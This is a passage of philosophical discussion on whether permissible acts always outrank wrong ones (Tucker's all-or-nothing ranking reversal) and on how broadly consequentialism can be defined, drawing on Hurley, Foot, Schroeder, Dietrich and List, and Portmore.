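Muñoz and Pummer hold that saving one child can be wrong and still be better than doing nothing, which is permissible. Tucker rejects this in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, because he thinks permissible acts are always better than wrong alternatives. In his view, saving one child is better than doing nothing when these are the only options, but worse when you could also save two.

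Tucker's explanation distinguishes, as Archer's did, how strongly reasons justify an act, require it and favour (or "commend") it. An act is permissible if its *justifying* weight is at least as great as the *requiring* weight of each alternative. He gives these numbers for illustration:

| | Justifying | Requiring |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 0 |
| Save one | 100 | 100 |
| Save two | 200 | 200 |

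Without the third row, doing nothing and saving one are both permissible, since 500 is more than 100 and 100 is more than 0. When you can also save two, doing nothing is still permissible because 500 is more than 200, but saving one is wrong because 100 is less than 200. *Commending* weight ranks acts that are both permissible or both wrong. Saving a child has more commending weight than protecting your arms, so saving one ranks above doing nothing when both are permissible. When saving one is wrong, it ranks below doing nothing, however much commending weight it has.

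Tucker defends this with a story about a boy whose father tells him to clean his room and not do the dishes, while his mother tells him that doing the dishes would be better. The boy can't follow both parents. Tucker takes "better" to express a recommendation, so he thinks that anyone who calls saving one child wrong but better than doing nothing gives the same sort of conflicting advice.

The obvious objection is that someone who refuses to save the second child ought still to save the first. Tucker agrees, but treats this as advice for a person who has ruled out saving both. If saving both is set aside, doing nothing and saving one are both conditionally permissible, but saving one is conditionally better because it has greater commending weight.

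Part of the disagreement seems to be about the word "better". Tucker accepts that saving one always has more commending weight than doing nothing, and Muñoz could reply that this is close to what he meant by "better". The word can also describe states. A world where one of the children survives is presumably better than a world where neither does, at least if a life matters more than your arms, and the option of saving both doesn't change that.

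None of these rankings is what Sawin needs. A fixed ranking puts saving one above doing nothing, although when you could also save two, doing nothing is permissible and saving one is not. Tucker's ranking never places a wrong act above a permissible alternative, but whether saving one ranks above doing nothing depends on the available options. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, study relations that may vary in this way, but require that an option ranked strictly above another stay above it when other options are removed. Tucker's ranking doesn't meet even this requirement, because doing nothing ranks above saving one only when saving two is possible.

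### Whether doing right is always making something

Sawin's last step also depends on his broad definition of consequentialism, which covers any theory that we can express as "doing right is making X", for some X. Peterdjones asked why an ordering should be enough, and whether showing that consequentialism also needs rules would equally prove that it was really deontology. He thought it misleading to name a mixed theory after one of its parts. One answer in the thread was that every consequentialist theory produces a set of rules, so we should call a set of rules deontology only if it couldn't be consequentialist.

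The difficulty is what "making" means. Hurley's *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* distinguishes two senses of bringing something about. In the *deflationary* sense, whatever you do, you bring it about that you have done it. In the *rationalizing* sense, you bring something about only if you act in order to make the world a certain way. If you give money to prevent a famine, you bring it about that you have donated, and your reason is a state of the world you hope to produce. If you keep a promise, you bring it about that you have kept it, but your reason may be respect for the person you made it to.

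In the deflationary sense, every moral theory fits Sawin's definition. We can let X be "a right act", since anyone who does right makes it the case that somebody has done right. The definition then covers the Ten Commandments and a rule against stepping on cracks. In the rationalizing sense, the definition excludes people who keep their promises out of respect.

Some philosophers think that all action aims at states. Hurley quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that to act or refrain is "to promote or to prevent things". Hurley thinks this looks plausible mainly because it belongs to a group of views that support one another. If value belongs to states, it is natural to think that all reasons are reasons to promote states, that all acts aim at them and that all desires are for them. We could start from any of these views and argue for the rest. But people often give reasons of other kinds. A cook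 breaks eggs because she is making an omelette, and she is making an omelette because she is preparing breakfast for her family. Each act gets its reason from the larger act it is part of. Hurley's distinction between such reasons and reasons to promote states doesn't refute the state-centred view, but it does mean that defenders of that view need to argue for it.

Defenders of the axiomatic argument might say that someone who keeps a promise wants there to be a state in which she has kept it. But if she aimed at having kept as many promises as possible, she would have a reason to promise people trivial things just to add to the total. If she aimed at having broken as few as possible, she would have a reason to stop making promises. We can avoid both results by describing more carefully the state she aims at. But we find the right description by checking which acts it would recommend, so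 we are using our views about acts to choose the states.

### Whether a high rank is goodness

Consequentialism also needs the higher-ranked states to be *better*. Philippa Foot (1985), in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, doubted that we understand the phrase "good state of affairs" as consequentialists use it. She thought it could have a sense within morality, where benevolence gives us other people's good as an aim. But she thought other virtues, such as justice, limit how we may pursue that aim. On her view, we can't derive what justice allows from the goodness of states.

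Agent-relative rankings have a related problem. If your ranking puts your own honesty above the prevention of five thefts by Tom, the outcome in which you stay honest needn't be better overall or better *for you*. It must be better in a third sense, "relative to you". Mark Schroeder, in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and "Good"* (2007), questioned whether the ordinary word "good" has this sense. We could stipulate that an outcome is better relative to you if you ought to prefer it or bring it about. But then the ranking can't explain why you ought to be honest, and it loses the appeal of the idea that doing what is best can't be wrong.

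People could agree on every verdict and still have this dispute. *What Matters and How It Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) describes a moral theory in terms of which properties of the options matter and how they matter. Two theories can differ on these and still permit exactly the same acts. Suppose you have broken a promise to help your sister move house. According to one theory, you did wrong because the world now contains a broken promise, and according to another, because you owed her your help. Both condemn what you did, but only the second makes it obvious why she is the one you should apologize to.

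Sawin's best reply is that he meant "consequentialist" only to describe a theory's structure. He did say that it would be odd, "on a purely definitional level", to accept his axioms and deny that consequentialism is right. Portmore, a leading defender of consequentialism, gives him some support. In *Consequentialism*, he says that the view's defining feature is that it ranks outcomes and takes the moral status of acts to be some increasing function of that ranking. He adds that consequentialists agree about little else.

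This definition doesn't require maximizing. A morality that requires only that we avoid making things worse satisfies it, since a higher-ranked outcome never turns a permissible act into a wrong one. So someone who wants only to show that a morality counts as consequentialist need not close the gap between not making things worse and maximizing. The definition does still exclude some views. If it is better that one child survives than that neither does, the all-or-nothing verdicts don't satisfy the definition, because they make the act with the better outcome wrong and the act with the worse one permissible.

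Other definitions are stricter. For Jamieson and Elliot, acts are right or wrong "in virtue of their consequences", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. A deontologist whose verdicts happen to match a ranking can deny both claims. She could accept Portmore's wording, at least if outcomes may include the acts themselves, without changing her reasons for refusing to push someone off a bridge.
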